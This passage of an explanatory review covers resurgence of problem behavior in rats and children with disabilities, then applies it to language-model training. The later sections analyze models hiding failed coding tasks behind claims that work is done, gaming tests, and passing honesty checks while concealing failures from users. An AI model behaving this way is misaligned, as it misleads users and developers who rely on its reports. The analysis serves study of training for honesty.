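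| Group | Length of each off session | Total off time in treatment | Old lever in the first test session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rewarded | None | None | Clear resurgence |
| Shortest | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | Resurgence, not reliably less than in the always-rewarded group |
| Half-length | 15 minutes | 90 minutes | Some resurgence, but reliably less |
| Escalating | 5 minutes, rising to 30 | 105 minutes | No reliable increase |
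| Equal-length | 30 minutes | 180 minutes | No reliable increase |

Shahan and colleagues conclude that the escalating and equal-length sessions eliminated resurgence and that the half-length sessions reduced it. The half-length and escalating groups differed less clearly than this suggests. Their total off time differed by only 15 minutes, and their response rates in the test did not differ reliably. With nine or ten rats per group, the experiment could also have missed a small increase in responding.

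Resurgence fell exponentially as the average off session got longer. On such a curve, shortening the off sessions from 30 minutes to 15 reduces protection only a little, while shortening them to 5 reduces it much more. Resurgence in the escalating group was about what the curve predicts for its average of 17.5 minutes, so the gradual increase may have added nothing by itself. A clinician might still prefer to start with five minutes because that is easier on the child.

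### What the practice costs during treatment

Off sessions can bring the old behavior back during treatment. The rats with shorter off sessions pressed the old lever more in them than in on sessions. In the equal-length group, pressing increased in the first five minutes of off sessions but not over the full half hour. A long session includes more time with little pressing, which lowers its average. But even in the first five minutes, rats with shorter off sessions tended to press more, so rats may also have learned more from the longer ones.

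Encouragingly, the groups did not differ reliably in total presses on the old lever during treatment. However, the rats probably made most of these presses in the first treatment session, before the groups were treated differently, which would hide a modest difference later. The groups also spent different amounts of time in treatment. The fairest comparison is between the always-rewarded and equal-length groups, which both had 390 minutes. In that comparison, practice without reward removed the later resurgence with no detectable increase in old-lever presses during treatment.

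Rats that had off sessions pressed the second lever less overall, but they learned to slow down when food was unavailable and quickly speed up when it returned. For a child, this would mean asking less on a day when the tablet is unavailable and asking normally the next day, which is what most parents would want.

### How the choice model accounts for practice

The original choice model wrongly predicted that off sessions would make resurgence worse. An example shows how the revised model avoids this. Suppose hitting earned a child the tablet 60 times an hour for three sessions. In the next five sessions, which are treatment, the card earns the tablet at the same rate, either in every session or only in the first, third and fifth. Then the card stops working. The calculation uses the same simplified weights and illustrative values as the earlier examples.

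| First session after the card stops working | Card worked in all five sessions | Card worked in three of five |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting's share of the total value | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Hits a minute, original model | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Hits a minute, with learning about the absence of reward | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Practice raises hitting's share in both versions of the model. In the revised version, the child also learns that neither response earns anything when the card fails, which outweighs the loss of value. The last row takes the strength of that learning from the 2025 rat study and applies only the term for the absence of reward, so the numbers do not predict how a real child would behave.

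Shahan and colleagues assumed that longer off sessions raise the ceiling on this learning, which they call dm, in a straight line:

dm = 7.60 × (off time ÷ on time) + 2.70

The ceiling is 2.70 for rats that always had reward available, about 4.0 for the shortest off sessions, 6.50 for half-length sessions and 10.30 for equal-length ones. For the escalating group, the ceiling rises from about 4.0 in the first off session to 10.30 in the last.

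The straight line comes from research on other signals, in which Kalmbach and colleagues found that animals' ability to tell when a sound meant reward improved linearly with the ratio of unrewarded to rewarded time. Shahan and colleagues estimated ceilings only for the groups at the two ends of their line, always-rewarded and equal-length, and read the ceilings for the three groups in between off the line. The model explained 94% of the variance, which is more impressive than if each group's ceiling had been estimated separately. However, it predicted too small an increase in old presses during the shortest off sessions, and too much rising and falling between on and off sessions in the equal-length group.

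Another difficulty is that every on session lasted 30 minutes, so the ratio and the length of the off sessions changed together. In Browning and Shahan's experiments with lights and tones, the rats had rewarded and unrewarded periods of about a minute each. They showed resurgence, although they should have had good protection if only the ratio mattered. They may have relied on the lights and tones instead of the absence of food, or a minute may be too short to teach an animal about a long absence. In a clinic, this affects whether brief red-card periods also prepare a child for an afternoon without the tablet.

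### People pressing buttons

Smith and Greer tested the method in 2023 with adults recruited online, who did a computer task. One group alternated between periods when the replacement response earned a reward and periods when it did not. Two other groups received constant reward, one on a dense schedule and one on a lean schedule. The alternating group tended to make fewer old responses across treatment and testing combined. Shahan and colleagues report that this group's old responses rose in the periods without reward and fell in the periods with it, but totaled fewer during treatment than with constant reward. If the same happened with children, practice would reduce hitting even before the test.

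A milder form of practice reduces the reward in some sessions instead of removing it. A child might get the tablet for ten seconds instead of a minute, so that asking always earns something. This kind of practice did not help in Ritchey's second experiment with points. Context theory could explain why it failed when the test removed all points, since the participants had never practiced earning nothing. That would not explain why it also failed when the replacement kept earning the low number of points, which they had already experienced. People may need a clear contrast between reward and no reward to learn that the old response won't work. Ritchey, Kuroda and Podlesnik published a study of alternating large and small rewards in 2025, and Shahan and colleagues still count the approach among the variations worth testing in clinics.

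All of these adults had used an unimportant button for only a short time. Even the clearest result from them is little help in estimating how many off sessions a child would need after years of getting a tablet by hitting.

### What is known about children

The closest clinical evidence comes from the home studies by Wacker and colleagues, in which resurgence shrank over repeated tests without reward. Shahan and colleagues list the 2011 home study among those in which alternating periods with and without reward reduced resurgence. However, the extra months of treatment between tests may explain part of the benefit. Greer and colleagues' experiment on the order of thinning steps doesn't isolate the effect of practice without reward either.

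A randomized trial now under way should give a more direct answer. NIH describes it as the first to test whether the method reduces resurgence of severe problem behavior in children with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The trial's registration, Rutgers' *Extensions of Resurgence as Choice*, lists one treatment with contingency discrimination training and one without. The researchers plan to enroll 30 children aged 3 to 17 and compare problem behavior in the first six sessions after requests stop working. The people who assess the outcomes will not know which treatment a child received, which is a useful safeguard because the team includes people who developed the method. Utah State University's *Behavioral Science Improves Treatments for Children with Intellectual Development Disorders* (2023) reports that Shahan is working with Greer and Fisher at Rutgers under a five-year,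 $3 million grant renewal.

The trial began in February 2023 and was still recruiting in April 2026. The researchers expect to finish collecting the main results in November 2027. With about 15 children in each group, they could detect an effect as large as the one in rats, but might miss a smaller one that would still matter to families.

### Is it fair to ignore a good request?

In an off session, a child asks the way the therapist taught and gets no reward. If the session lasts half an hour, the child may become distressed, hit someone or stop asking. Clinicians already try to minimize extinction because it can provoke bursts of problem behavior and aggression, and they have even more reason to do so when they want to keep the response.

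But ordinary treatment has this drawback too. A therapist who thins a schedule to one minute of green and four minutes of red also withholds the tablet for most of the session, though a card warns the child. If the therapist never lets a request fail without warning, the first such failure will probably happen at home, where a tired parent may give in to the hitting. An off session in a clinic has padded surfaces, trained staff and a planned end. The therapist can also start with five minutes, as in the escalating group, and extend the time only once the child copes.

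This argument is weaker for children whose self-injury could do serious damage in the first off session. These children also have the most to gain if the method works, but the trial excludes children whose self-injury during assessment poses a risk of serious or permanent harm. So even if the trial gets a good result, therapists will have no direct evidence that off sessions are safe for these children.

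## Does teaching several replacement responses help?

Practice without reward teaches a child that hitting still earns nothing when a request fails. A therapist could also teach the child a second way to ask, such as pressing a button that plays the words "tablet, please." If handing over a card doesn't work, the child may then try the button before hitting anyone.

In serial training, the therapist teaches the requests one after another. At first, the therapist gives the child the tablet for using the card. Once the child uses the card reliably, the therapist stops rewarding it and rewards the button instead, and later replaces the button with another request, such as an icon on a speech app. The therapist never rewards hitting. A therapist can also put several ways of asking within reach, whether or not the child has learned them. Serial training can take dozens of sessions, while laying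 out an extra card takes seconds, so it matters whether any benefit comes from the training or from having several ways to ask.

How much a second request can help also depends on why the first one failed. If a parent didn't notice the card, the button may still get the child the tablet. If the tablet's battery is dead, no request will work, and a second one can only delay the hitting or take its place. Nearly all the experiments on this question resemble the dead-battery case, because they use the three-phase test, in which every response stops earning reward.

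### Why it might work

In the choice model, hitting competes with all of the child's requests combined. The value of each response depends on the rewards it has produced, with recent sessions counting most. Fuhrman (2019), in *Resurgence Following Interdependent and Traditional Differential Reinforcement of Alternative Behavior*, points out that this model makes predictions about several replacement responses, while momentum theory does not. Three requests might have more combined value than one, which would leave hitting with a smaller share of the total.

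Whether several replacement responses help depends on how much reward they have earned. In the earlier example, hitting earned the tablet 60 times an hour for three sessions, and treatment then rewarded replacement behavior at the same rate for three sessions. Here, one child uses the card throughout treatment, and another learns the card, the button and the app, one in each session. The table shows the values after one more session in which no response earns the tablet, using the same simplified weights as before.

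| Response | Child taught one request | Child taught three |
|---|---|---|
| App (taught last) | – | 11.6 |
| Button | – | 7.7 |
| Card (taught first) | 25.1 | 5.8 |
| All requests together | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| Hitting | 11.8 | 11.8 |

Hitting has 32% of the total value for both children. Three requests that share the same amount of reward are worth no more than one, so in this version of the model, extra requests help only if teaching them brings extra reward. (In the full model the weights also depend on how much each response has earned, so the totals would differ somewhat.)

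Serial training could also work through recency, if the responses that a person gave up most recently resurge first. When the app fails, the child would go back to the button, then the card, and only then to hitting.

If recency decides the order, the responses should reappear in the reverse of the order in which the child learned them. If value decides, the app should be the most common request, but hitting need not come last. In the table, hitting is slightly ahead of the app, and a child whose hitting was rewarded for years would have more reason to hit first. Researchers call it a primacy effect when the oldest response returns most strongly.

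### From switches to real requests

The first results were promising. Lambert, Dayton and colleagues (2015), in *Serial alternative response training as intervention for target response resurgence*, studied three adults with developmental disabilities, who flipped switches that stood in for problem behavior and requests. When reward stopped, the adults made more replacement responses if they had learned several replacements one after another than if they had learned only one, and the old response resurged less.

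Lambert, Bloom and colleagues (2017), in *Serial functional communication training*, then compared serial training with the ordinary treatment in two children with problem behavior. Problem behavior made up a smaller percentage of the children's responses after serial training. But in both children, problem behavior returned more strongly than any single request, which is a primacy effect. One child's responses came back in reverse order, as recency predicts, while the other child's requests never resurged.

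Hitting can fall as a percentage of responses without becoming less frequent. If a child hits ten times and asks ten times, hitting makes up 50% of responses. If the child still hits ten times but asks 30 times, it makes up 25%.

Loder-Lafferty, Zangrillo and colleagues (2025) described other weaknesses in the comparison before running their own, in *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior*. Some of the requests used an object, such as a card or a switch, and others, such as signs, did not. An object in view may prompt a child to use it. One child also received different amounts of reward in the two treatments. Finally, the children went through the ordinary treatment and its test first, so they had already had some practice at going without reward by the test of serial training.

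Schmitz, Contreras and colleagues (2019), in *Variations of Functional Communication Training and Their Effects on Resurgence*, taught three autistic boys aged 4, 9 and 12 four ways to make a request, one after another: handing over a card, pressing a speech button, making a sign and saying a phrase. All three had nearly stopped their problem behavior by the end of teaching. The researchers then stopped rewarding any response.

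Tom, the youngest, averaged 2.7 instances of problem behavior a minute, which made up 82% of his responses. Craig, who was nine, made only two requests in four ten-minute sessions, both with the sign he had learned third. Aggression made up 80% of his responses, but this was only about six acts in 40 minutes, or 2% of his baseline rate. Ron, the oldest, showed no resurgence, but he made only four requests, all in the first session and all spoken, the form he had learned last. Knowing four ways to ask didn't guarantee that a boy would keep asking. The boys were never tested after learning just one request, so the results can't show whether serial training was better than the usual treatment.

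Schmitz and colleagues then tried to get the boys to switch between requests more readily by rewarding a request only if it differed from the previous two. In the second test, Tom made 46 requests, twice as many as in the first, and his problem behavior fell to 1.55 a minute. Craig made only four requests, and his aggression rose to 0.7 a minute. Ron never learned to vary his requests. He kept pressing the speech button, and when the therapists took it away, he settled on the sign. Tom had already been through one test, so his improvement may partly reflect practice.

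### Teaching or availability?

In the early comparisons, participants who had serial training also had more responses to choose from in the test. Diaz-Salvat, St. Peter and Shuler (2020), in *Increased number of responses may account for reduced resurgence following serial training*, separated the effects of training type and number of options in three experiments. When both differed, they found less resurgence after serial training, as Lambert's team had. When they held the number of options constant, serial training made no consistent difference. When they taught everyone a single replacement and varied only the number of options, they found more resurgence with fewer options.

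The number of available responses seemed to matter, even when nobody had taught the extra ones. Neither recency nor value can easily explain this, because a person can't return to a response they have never learned, and a response that has never been rewarded has no value in the choice model.

A simpler explanation is that the responses in these experiments were too similar, since they were all circles on a screen. Someone whose usual circle stops working may start clicking around. If 60 clicks fall at random on two circles, the old one gets about 30, but if they fall on four, it gets about 15. The old response appears to halve, even though the person's inclination to return to it or to use a replacement hasn't changed. A child looking for a card doesn't hit someone by accident, so the benefit of teaching several responses might disappear in a clinic.

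In a dissertation with 27 undergraduates, Kranak found that teaching several replacement responses, either in series or at the same time, kept replacement responding going and limited resurgence better than teaching one. But the students also used two control responses that had never earned anything, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit was just variable behavior after the reward stopped.

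Schwartz (2019), in *Multiple alternative responses and resurgence*, compared teaching two responses one after the other with rewarding them in alternate sessions. The old response resurged either way. It resurged more after alternation in the first comparison but not in the second, so this small study gives no firm reason to prefer either order.

Fuhrman, Fisher and colleagues (2021) avoided repeated tests by comparing separate groups of neurotypical adults. Teaching several responses did not consistently reduce resurgence. It increased the total number of old and replacement responses in the test, and the old response made up a smaller share of that total. The two children showed the same pattern. The old and new responses again resembled each other, so the adults may have been spreading their responses among them, as Kranak's students did.

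Experiments with rats could have settled some of this, since researchers control everything a rat has ever earned for pressing a lever. But in *Examining resurgence in rats following expanded‐operant treatments*, Nist and Shahan (2023) described the results of the few direct tests so far as limited and unclear.

### Four pairs in a clinic

Loder-Lafferty and colleagues designed their study to remove most of these problems. The eight participants, aged 7 to 16, all had severe problem behavior. In each of four pairs, one participant learned three requests in series and the other learned one. The requests all used an object, such as a card or a speech device, and none resembled hitting. A black card that never earned anything served as a control. The participant with one request stayed in treatment until the two had earned about the same number of rewards. In the first pair, one earned 320 and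 the other 319. Each participant then had three test sessions in a row without reward, usually five minutes each.

Problem behavior resurged in three of the four participants who had learned three requests and in two of the four who had learned one. The table gives problem behavior as a proportion of baseline.

| Pair | First session, three requests | First session, one request | All sessions, three requests | All sessions, one request |
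|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | 3.00 | 2.11 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 4.29 | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first session, the participants with three requests did better on average (1.05 against 1.82), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.88). Over the whole test, they did worse in three pairs. Most of the first-session advantage came from the second pair, Henry and Deavon, and it didn't last. Henry, who had three requests, started at 1.36 times his baseline, but his average over the whole test implies about six times baseline in the last two sessions. Deavon, who had one request, started much higher and then fell to about twice his baseline. For Henry, the extra requests may only have delayed resurgence.

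Broken equipment makes the later sessions harder to interpret. Deavon and Cooper, who was in the first pair, both destroyed their speech devices in the first session. This left Deavon with no way to make requests, while Cooper could still make two kinds of request with cards. Loder-Lafferty and colleagues think the missing devices may have inflated problem behavior in both boys, so they analyzed the first session separately.

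Requests persisted somewhat better. In three of the four pairs, the participant with three requests kept asking for longer in the first session. Participants with three requests also made their first request sooner, after an average of 8 seconds instead of 26. When problem behavior occurred, it began after about 35 seconds in this group, compared with 12 in the one-request group. This last comparison is biased in favor of teaching three requests because it leaves out participants who showed no problem behavior, two from the one-request group and one from the three-request group. Even if the delay is real, 23 extra seconds is not much time for a parent to step in.

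Three of the four participants first used the request they had been taught most recently, as recency predicts. But those three had also preferred that request just before the test, so they may have used it because it was their favorite. The other results fit recency less well. Cooper, the fourth participant, began with the request he had learned first, and none of the four tried all three requests before problem behavior appeared.

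The small groups could also have hidden a useful effect. With four people in each group, the statistical test that Loder-Lafferty and colleagues used can reach the conventional 5% threshold only if everyone in one group does better than everyone in the other. Both groups included someone with no problem behavior, so this could not happen. The comparison of delays had only three people in one group and two in the other, so no result could have reached the threshold. The lack of a significant difference is therefore very weak evidence against a moderate benefit.

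The pairs were also poorly matched in other respects. The researchers paired participants by when they enrolled, and always taught three requests to the one who enrolled first. In the first pair, one boy's problem behavior got him toys and the other's got people to stop blocking his way. The total amount of reward was close within pairs, but the rate was similar in only three of the four. These differences could have hidden a benefit or created the appearance of one.

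### Preventing hitting and keeping communication going

The evidence that teaching several requests prevents problem behavior is weak. The clearest reductions come from studies that used switches or circles on a screen instead of real problem behavior. When Diaz-Salvat and colleagues held the number of options constant, the advantage of serial training disappeared. Children with real problem behavior have mostly still shown it when none of their requests worked. Loder-Lafferty and colleagues are reluctant to recommend the method for this purpose. However, they did not combine it with thinning or with signals such as red and green cards, which most clinics would use, so it might still help when added to those.

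The method is also slow. Cooper learned his first request in two sessions, but needed 27 more to learn the other two. A therapist could spend that time on thinning, which the family will need in any case. Loder-Lafferty and colleagues suggest it may be better to establish one request, reduce problem behavior, and thin the schedule before teaching another.

A second request is easier to justify as a backup. A child whose speech device is broken or out of charge needs another way to ask for a drink, whether or not it reduces hitting, and two of the eight participants broke their devices within minutes. This reason doesn't depend on the evidence that children taught several requests keep asking for longer, which is tentative, and two of Schmitz's three boys hardly asked at all. A laminated card is cheap and has no battery. It can also work when the device fails, because the parent may still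 be able to provide what the child wants. A test that rewards no requests can't assess that situation. One backup is probably enough, because even the participants who knew three requests didn't try them all before problem behavior began.

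## Would resurgence be expected in a language model whose reward for honesty is reduced?

Developers of language models can face a problem much like the therapist's. Suppose a developer trains a coding model by giving it a reward of 1 whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. When a problem is too hard, the model can admit that it failed, which earns nothing, or submit a broken program and say the work is done, which earns the reward if the tests miss the fault. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when only success is rewarded, a long-shot attempt always has a higher expected reward than a safe fallback. The developer therefore starts rewarding admissions too. Soon the model admits nearly all of its failures, and the developer reduces the reward for admissions.

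Hiding a failure is like hitting, and admitting it is like handing over the card. The developer's reason for reducing the reward also resembles the family's. Someone has to check that a task really failed before rewarding the admission, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that the stronger checks cost too much to run on every response. Whether the model then goes back to hiding failures depends on how training changes it.

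### Training and use

A language model's weights are numbers that determine how probable each possible response is. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and a program or another model scores them. A policy-gradient method then adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring responses more probable. GRPO, a common version, compares each score with the average for its group. If six of eight responses admit a failure and score 1, and two hide it and score 0, the average is 0.75. Each admission is 0.25 above average and each concealment is 0.75 below, so the update makes admissions more probable. If all eight responses get the same score, the update changes nothing.

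Developers usually fix a language model's weights after training and then release it. A child who hands over a card and gets nothing on Saturday may behave differently on Sunday, but a model with fixed weights will respond to the same prompt with the same probabilities on both days. Missing reward therefore can't cause resurgence in that model. It could change the weights only if the developer resumed training, for instance on users' ratings. The model may still hide more failures in use than it did in training because users' prompts differ from the training prompts, but that would be closer to renewal than to resurgence. An angry reply to an honest admission can also affect the rest of that conversation, since each response depends on the text before it.

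### When neither response earns anything

The standard test of resurgence stops all reward. To see what this would do to a model in training, suppose it admits 95% of its failures and hides the other 5%. This is an illustration that treats the response to a failed task as a choice between two options and ignores all other training. In a plain policy-gradient update, the expected change in the log-odds of honesty (the logarithm of the odds, here 19 to 1) is proportional to:

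h(1 − h)(RH − RC)

- h is the probability of an honest admission, so h(1 − h) is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.
- RH is the average reward for honesty.
- RC is the average reward for concealment.

If both rewards are zero, the expected change is zero, and the model goes on admitting 95% of its failures. A child in this situation would typically hit more for a while, then gradually stop both hitting and asking.

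The result is the same if the algorithm compares each reward with an older, higher average, so that every response now scores 1 below it. In 100 episodes with 95 admissions and 5 concealments, each admission lowers the log-odds of honesty by 0.05 units and each concealment raises them by 0.95. The decreases and increases both total 4.75, so they cancel. A batch may shift honesty a little by chance, but the updates don't favor concealment.

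### When hiding still pays

The developer is unlikely to stop rewarding programs that pass the tests. Suppose one in five concealed failures passes the tests and earns a reward of 1, so hiding a failure earns 0.2 on average. The table shows the expected change in the log-odds of honesty per unit of learning rate, which sets the size of the updates.

| Share of admissions that earn 1 | Average reward for honesty | Expected change |
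|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | +0.038 |
| Half | 0.5 | +0.014 |
| One in five | 0.2 | 0 |
| One in ten | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| None | 0 | −0.010 |

Halving the reward for honesty only slows the rise in honesty. Honesty declines when its average reward falls below 0.2, however large or small the cut is. In contrast, Shahan's rats pressed the old lever more after larger cuts, even though pressing it earned nothing.

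The decline also wouldn't subside on its own. It would speed up at first, because h(1 − h) grows from 0.0475 to 0.25 as honesty falls from 95% to 50%. The decline would be ordinary learning about which response earns more reward, like the clinical relapse that follows when parents start giving in to a child's hitting again.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derived the same threshold for models that judge whether a program is correct. A model can claim without proof that the program works, which always earns a reward, or report a bug with an example, which earns a reward only if the example is valid. Honesty should survive if the share of valid examples times their reward exceeds the reward for the unproven claim. They also tested this threshold on logic puzzles, in which a model says whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In one control condition for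 the puzzles, the honest answer earned a reward at random, whether or not the model's supporting work was valid. All nine control runs that started below the threshold ended with almost no honest answers.

With a plain policy gradient, halving the reward for honesty has the same expected effect as giving it half as often. Li and colleagues show that when scores are measured from the group average, the expected update depends on the probability of a change in reward multiplied by its size. But standard GRPO also divides by the spread of scores in the group, which breaks this equivalence. Suppose hiding earns nothing and every admission earns the same amount. Cutting that amount from 1 to 0.5 halves both the scores' differences from the average and their spread, so the update stays the same, but rewarding only half of the admissions changes it.

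### What the model learns on other tasks

The calculation so far leaves out the tasks on which the model succeeds, where "the task is done" is true and earns a reward. The same weights produce this sentence after successes and failures, so making it more probable after a success may also make it more probable after a failure. Bottman and Oblomkov included this effect in their analysis. In one model, they found that an update on either kind of item initially shifted the answers on both kinds about equally.

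Suppose the model succeeds as often as it fails, wrongly reports failure after 1% of its successes, and earns 1 more for a correct report after a success than for a wrong one. If updates on successes affect its reports after failures just as strongly, the push toward "done" is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1, or about 0.01. The average reward for honesty about failures must then exceed about 0.41, instead of 0.2, for that honesty to keep rising. If neither response to a failed task earns a reward, honesty falls by about 0.01 per unit of learning rate instead of staying the same.

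Hiding can therefore become more common even if it is not rewarded. Of the effects a plain policy gradient produces, this one looks most like resurgence. But it comes from the current reward for a similar sentence, whether or not hiding was ever rewarded, and it fades once the model reliably reports its successes.

### A pull toward an earlier model

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty helps keep the model's language normal while it learns from reward. It can also bring back old behavior when the reward for honesty is reduced, because it still pulls the model toward the reference model.

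In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show that when each prompt has its own adjustable probability, the log-odds of choosing one response over another settle at the reference model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β, the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model admits half of its failures, hiding them earns no reward, and the reward for honesty raises admissions to 95%. The odds of admission have then risen from 1 to 1 to 19 to 1. Halving the reward halves its contribution to the log-odds, so the odds fall to the square root of 19, or about 4.4 to 1, and the model admits about 81% of its failures.

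| Reward that remains | Odds of honesty | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Three-quarters | 9.1 to 1 | 90% |
| Half | 4.4 to 1 | 81% |
| One quarter | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Here hiding returns even though it earns no reward, and removing the last quarter of the reward for honesty brings back more than three times as much hiding as removing the first quarter. On a broad definition this is resurgence, since a suppressed behavior increases when a newer one loses reward. In animals, though, the old behavior rises and then fades, while the model's hiding settles at the reference model's rate and stays there, however much reward hiding used to earn. If the developer made the honest model the new reference before removing the reward, a step with no equivalent in treating a child, nothing would pull the model away from 95% honesty.

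The return could also be slow. Che and colleagues show that the pull toward the reference weakens when one response becomes nearly certain, because the factor h(1 − h) multiplies the pull as well as the effect of reward. A model that admitted 99.9% of its failures would at first return about 20 times more slowly, measured in log-odds, than one that admitted 95%. Its admission rate would still end at 50%. A developer who checked the model soon after removing the reward might therefore wrongly conclude that its honesty was secure.

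Real models may not reach these resting points. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the reward for formatting such as headers and lists, and the response leveled off short of the predicted point. The percentages in the table are therefore much less certain than the direction of change.

### Why the learning rule matters

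In the choice model, hitting makes up a larger share of responses when the card stops working because the card's value fades faster than the value of hitting. A plain policy gradient keeps no separate record of what each response has earned. Past rewards affect behavior only through the response probabilities they have produced, so the old behavior has no stored value that could outlast the new one's.

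Resurgence occurs in simulated organisms, so it does not require a living animal with frustration and a long memory. These organisms follow the evolutionary theory of behavior dynamics, which J. J. McDowell introduced in 2004. *Approximating McDowell's Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics with Stochastic Neural Networks* (Riley, 2022) describes each organism as a population of bitstrings, strings of ones and zeros that stand for possible behaviors. The organism emits one of these behaviors, and if it earns a reward, similar strings become more likely to be parents of the next generation. The program then recombines the parents' bits and adds random mutations.

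*Examining resurgence and repetition with the evolutionary theory of behavior dynamics* (Falligant, Hagopian and colleagues, 2022) reports repeated three-phase tests of 30 of these simulated organisms. The old behavior resurged in 156 of 180 tests (86.7%), compared with 87.5% in an earlier experiment with four pigeons. However, resurgence generally grew with repetition in the pigeons but not in the simulated organisms. *Modeling and quantifying resurgence in the Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics* (Klapes, Falligant and Hagopian, 2023) found that a version of Resurgence as Choice in Context described the organisms' behavior best, although they were not programmed with its equations.

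The organisms probably resurge because selection stops favoring the new behavior when its reward ends. Recombination and mutation then spread the population out, and some of it lands on the old behavior. This may require no memory of the old reward. A good test would compare the old behavior with one that was never rewarded. In Epstein's pigeons, the old behavior increased more. Likewise, if a language model starts hiding failures in the way that used to earn reward, that is better evidence of resurgence than a general increase in varied or careless answers.

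| Learning rule | Old behavior when all reward stops | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resurgence as Choice | Gains share, then fades | The new behavior's value falls faster |
| Plain policy gradient | No expected change | Neither response earns more than the other |
| Policy gradient with a reference model | Moves to the reference model's rate and stays | Reward no longer opposes the penalty |
| Evolutionary theory | Usually returns | Selection no longer favors the new behavior |

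The simulated organisms show that software can produce resurgence, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is in a language model. Riley notes that the evolutionary theory can't generalize across complex inputs, as language models constantly do. Also, without reward, the organisms' behavior keeps changing, while a plain policy gradient leaves a model unchanged. Some developers add a bonus for varied responses, which would make a model behave more like the organisms by pulling it toward using every response equally often.

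### Should a model know when honesty pays?

A child who has learned what the colored cards mean asks for the tablet when the green card is showing and stops asking when the red one is. Clinicians want this, because the child loses nothing by not asking when the tablet is unavailable. But users need a model to admit failure whether or not it is rewarded for doing so. A model that has learned the signals perfectly has still failed if it is honest only when honesty is rewarded.

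On Browning's discrimination index, the ideal score is 1.0 for a child learning the cards but 0.5 for a model's admissions, because the signal should not affect them.

A developer could create such a signal by accident. Suppose admitting a failure earns a reward only on tasks whose prompt mentions a grading script, while hiding one earns 0.2 on every task. The model will then become more honest when the prompt mentions the script and less honest otherwise. If the developer's honesty tests also mention the script, the model will pass them but still hide failures from users.

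The safer way to check less is to choose tasks at random and give the model no clue which ones will be checked. Clinicians call this a mixed schedule, and it is hard on children because many of their requests fail without warning. This is not a problem in policy gradient training, as long as the average reward for honesty stays high enough. Rarer rewards make individual updates noisier, so the developer should keep the average somewhat above the threshold.

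Signals are still useful for telling a model how much risk to take. Arora and colleagues trained a single model with five levels of reward for saying that it didn't know, and marked each level with an instruction. The instruction at the most cautious level was to "be quite careful and avoid guessing," and at the least cautious level it was always to attempt an answer. A user may reasonably want a guess sometimes and caution at other times, but the model should say when it is guessing, whichever instruction it is given.

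### Which clinical methods carry over

The rule that hitting must never earn the tablet carries over best to language models. If better tests stop concealed failures from earning any reward, even a small reward for honesty keeps honesty rising when training doesn't use a reference model. Better tests also help when it does, because the level at which honesty settles depends on the difference between the rewards for honesty and concealment. Better tests can therefore make up for some of the reduction in the reward for honesty.

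Small steps matter less for a model than for a child. In both worked cases, the final reward determines the final level of honesty, whether the developer reached that reward in one step or ten. Small steps mainly give the developer time to notice a decline and reverse it. However, Bottman and Oblomkov found that a model given a generous reward at first could stay honest after a cut to a reward that was too low when the same model started with it. The generous phase improved the model's ability to support its honest answers, so those answers were rewarded more often. It also weakened the pull from other items. The first benefit probably wouldn't extend to a plain admission of failure, which takes little skill, but the second might.

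Longer training can slow a later decline in honesty by making hiding very rare. If a model is 95% honest, a group of eight responses contains no hiding about two-thirds of the time. At 99.9% honesty, this rises to more than 99% of the time. If all honest responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing about hiding from such a group. But longer training doesn't change the reward needed to keep honesty rising, and when training uses a reference model, it doesn't change the level at which honesty settles.

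Practice without reward seems to lose its purpose for a language model. In Shahan and colleagues' account, a rat learns from the absence of food that the old lever won't produce food either. A language model normally receives its score only after it has responded, and the score is not part of the text it reads, so it can't use missing reward in the same way. Under a plain policy gradient, sessions in which neither response is rewarded would leave the model unchanged. With a reference model, quickly alternating these sessions with equally long rewarded ones would halve the average reward and lower honesty from 95% to about 81%. A more promising kind of practice would reward honesty even on tasks whose prompts suggest that nobody will check.

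The terminal probe may work better with models than with children, because a developer can copy the model, train the copy on the final reward and then discard it. Wang and colleagues describe a first check that takes less compute. They sample responses from the current model, score them under the old and new rewards, and calculate whether a behavior tends to go with a gain or a loss in score. This predicted the direction of early changes well, but a short probe can mislead. When they ranked several reward changes by how much each widened the gap between training scores and the scores of stronger judges, the ranking at about step 25 had largely reversed by step 200. A developer should therefore train the copy for about as long as the planned training.

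## What happens to honest behavior in models when the training for it stops?

When developers stop rewarding honesty, they usually go on to train the model on something else, such as mathematics or code. In several experiments, models became less honest or less safe during this later training. Only some of these experiments resemble resurgence, because in others the later training rewarded the old behavior again, as parents do when they give in to a child's hitting.

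### Models that stop saying "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four open models on competition mathematics. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, and only the correct one earned a reward. They then asked unanswerable questions, such as word problems missing a necessary number. All four models said "I don't know" far less often than before the training.

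The training contained only solvable questions, so the models had never earned a reward for a wrong answer to an unanswerable one. The result fits the prediction that rewarding models for saying "the task is done" after successes can also make them say it more often after failures. It isn't a clean test of resurgence, though, because the researchers had not first rewarded the models for admitting ignorance.

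In a second set of runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table shows how often each model then admitted ignorance on unanswerable questions.

| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, with the 10% | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, with the 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
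| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
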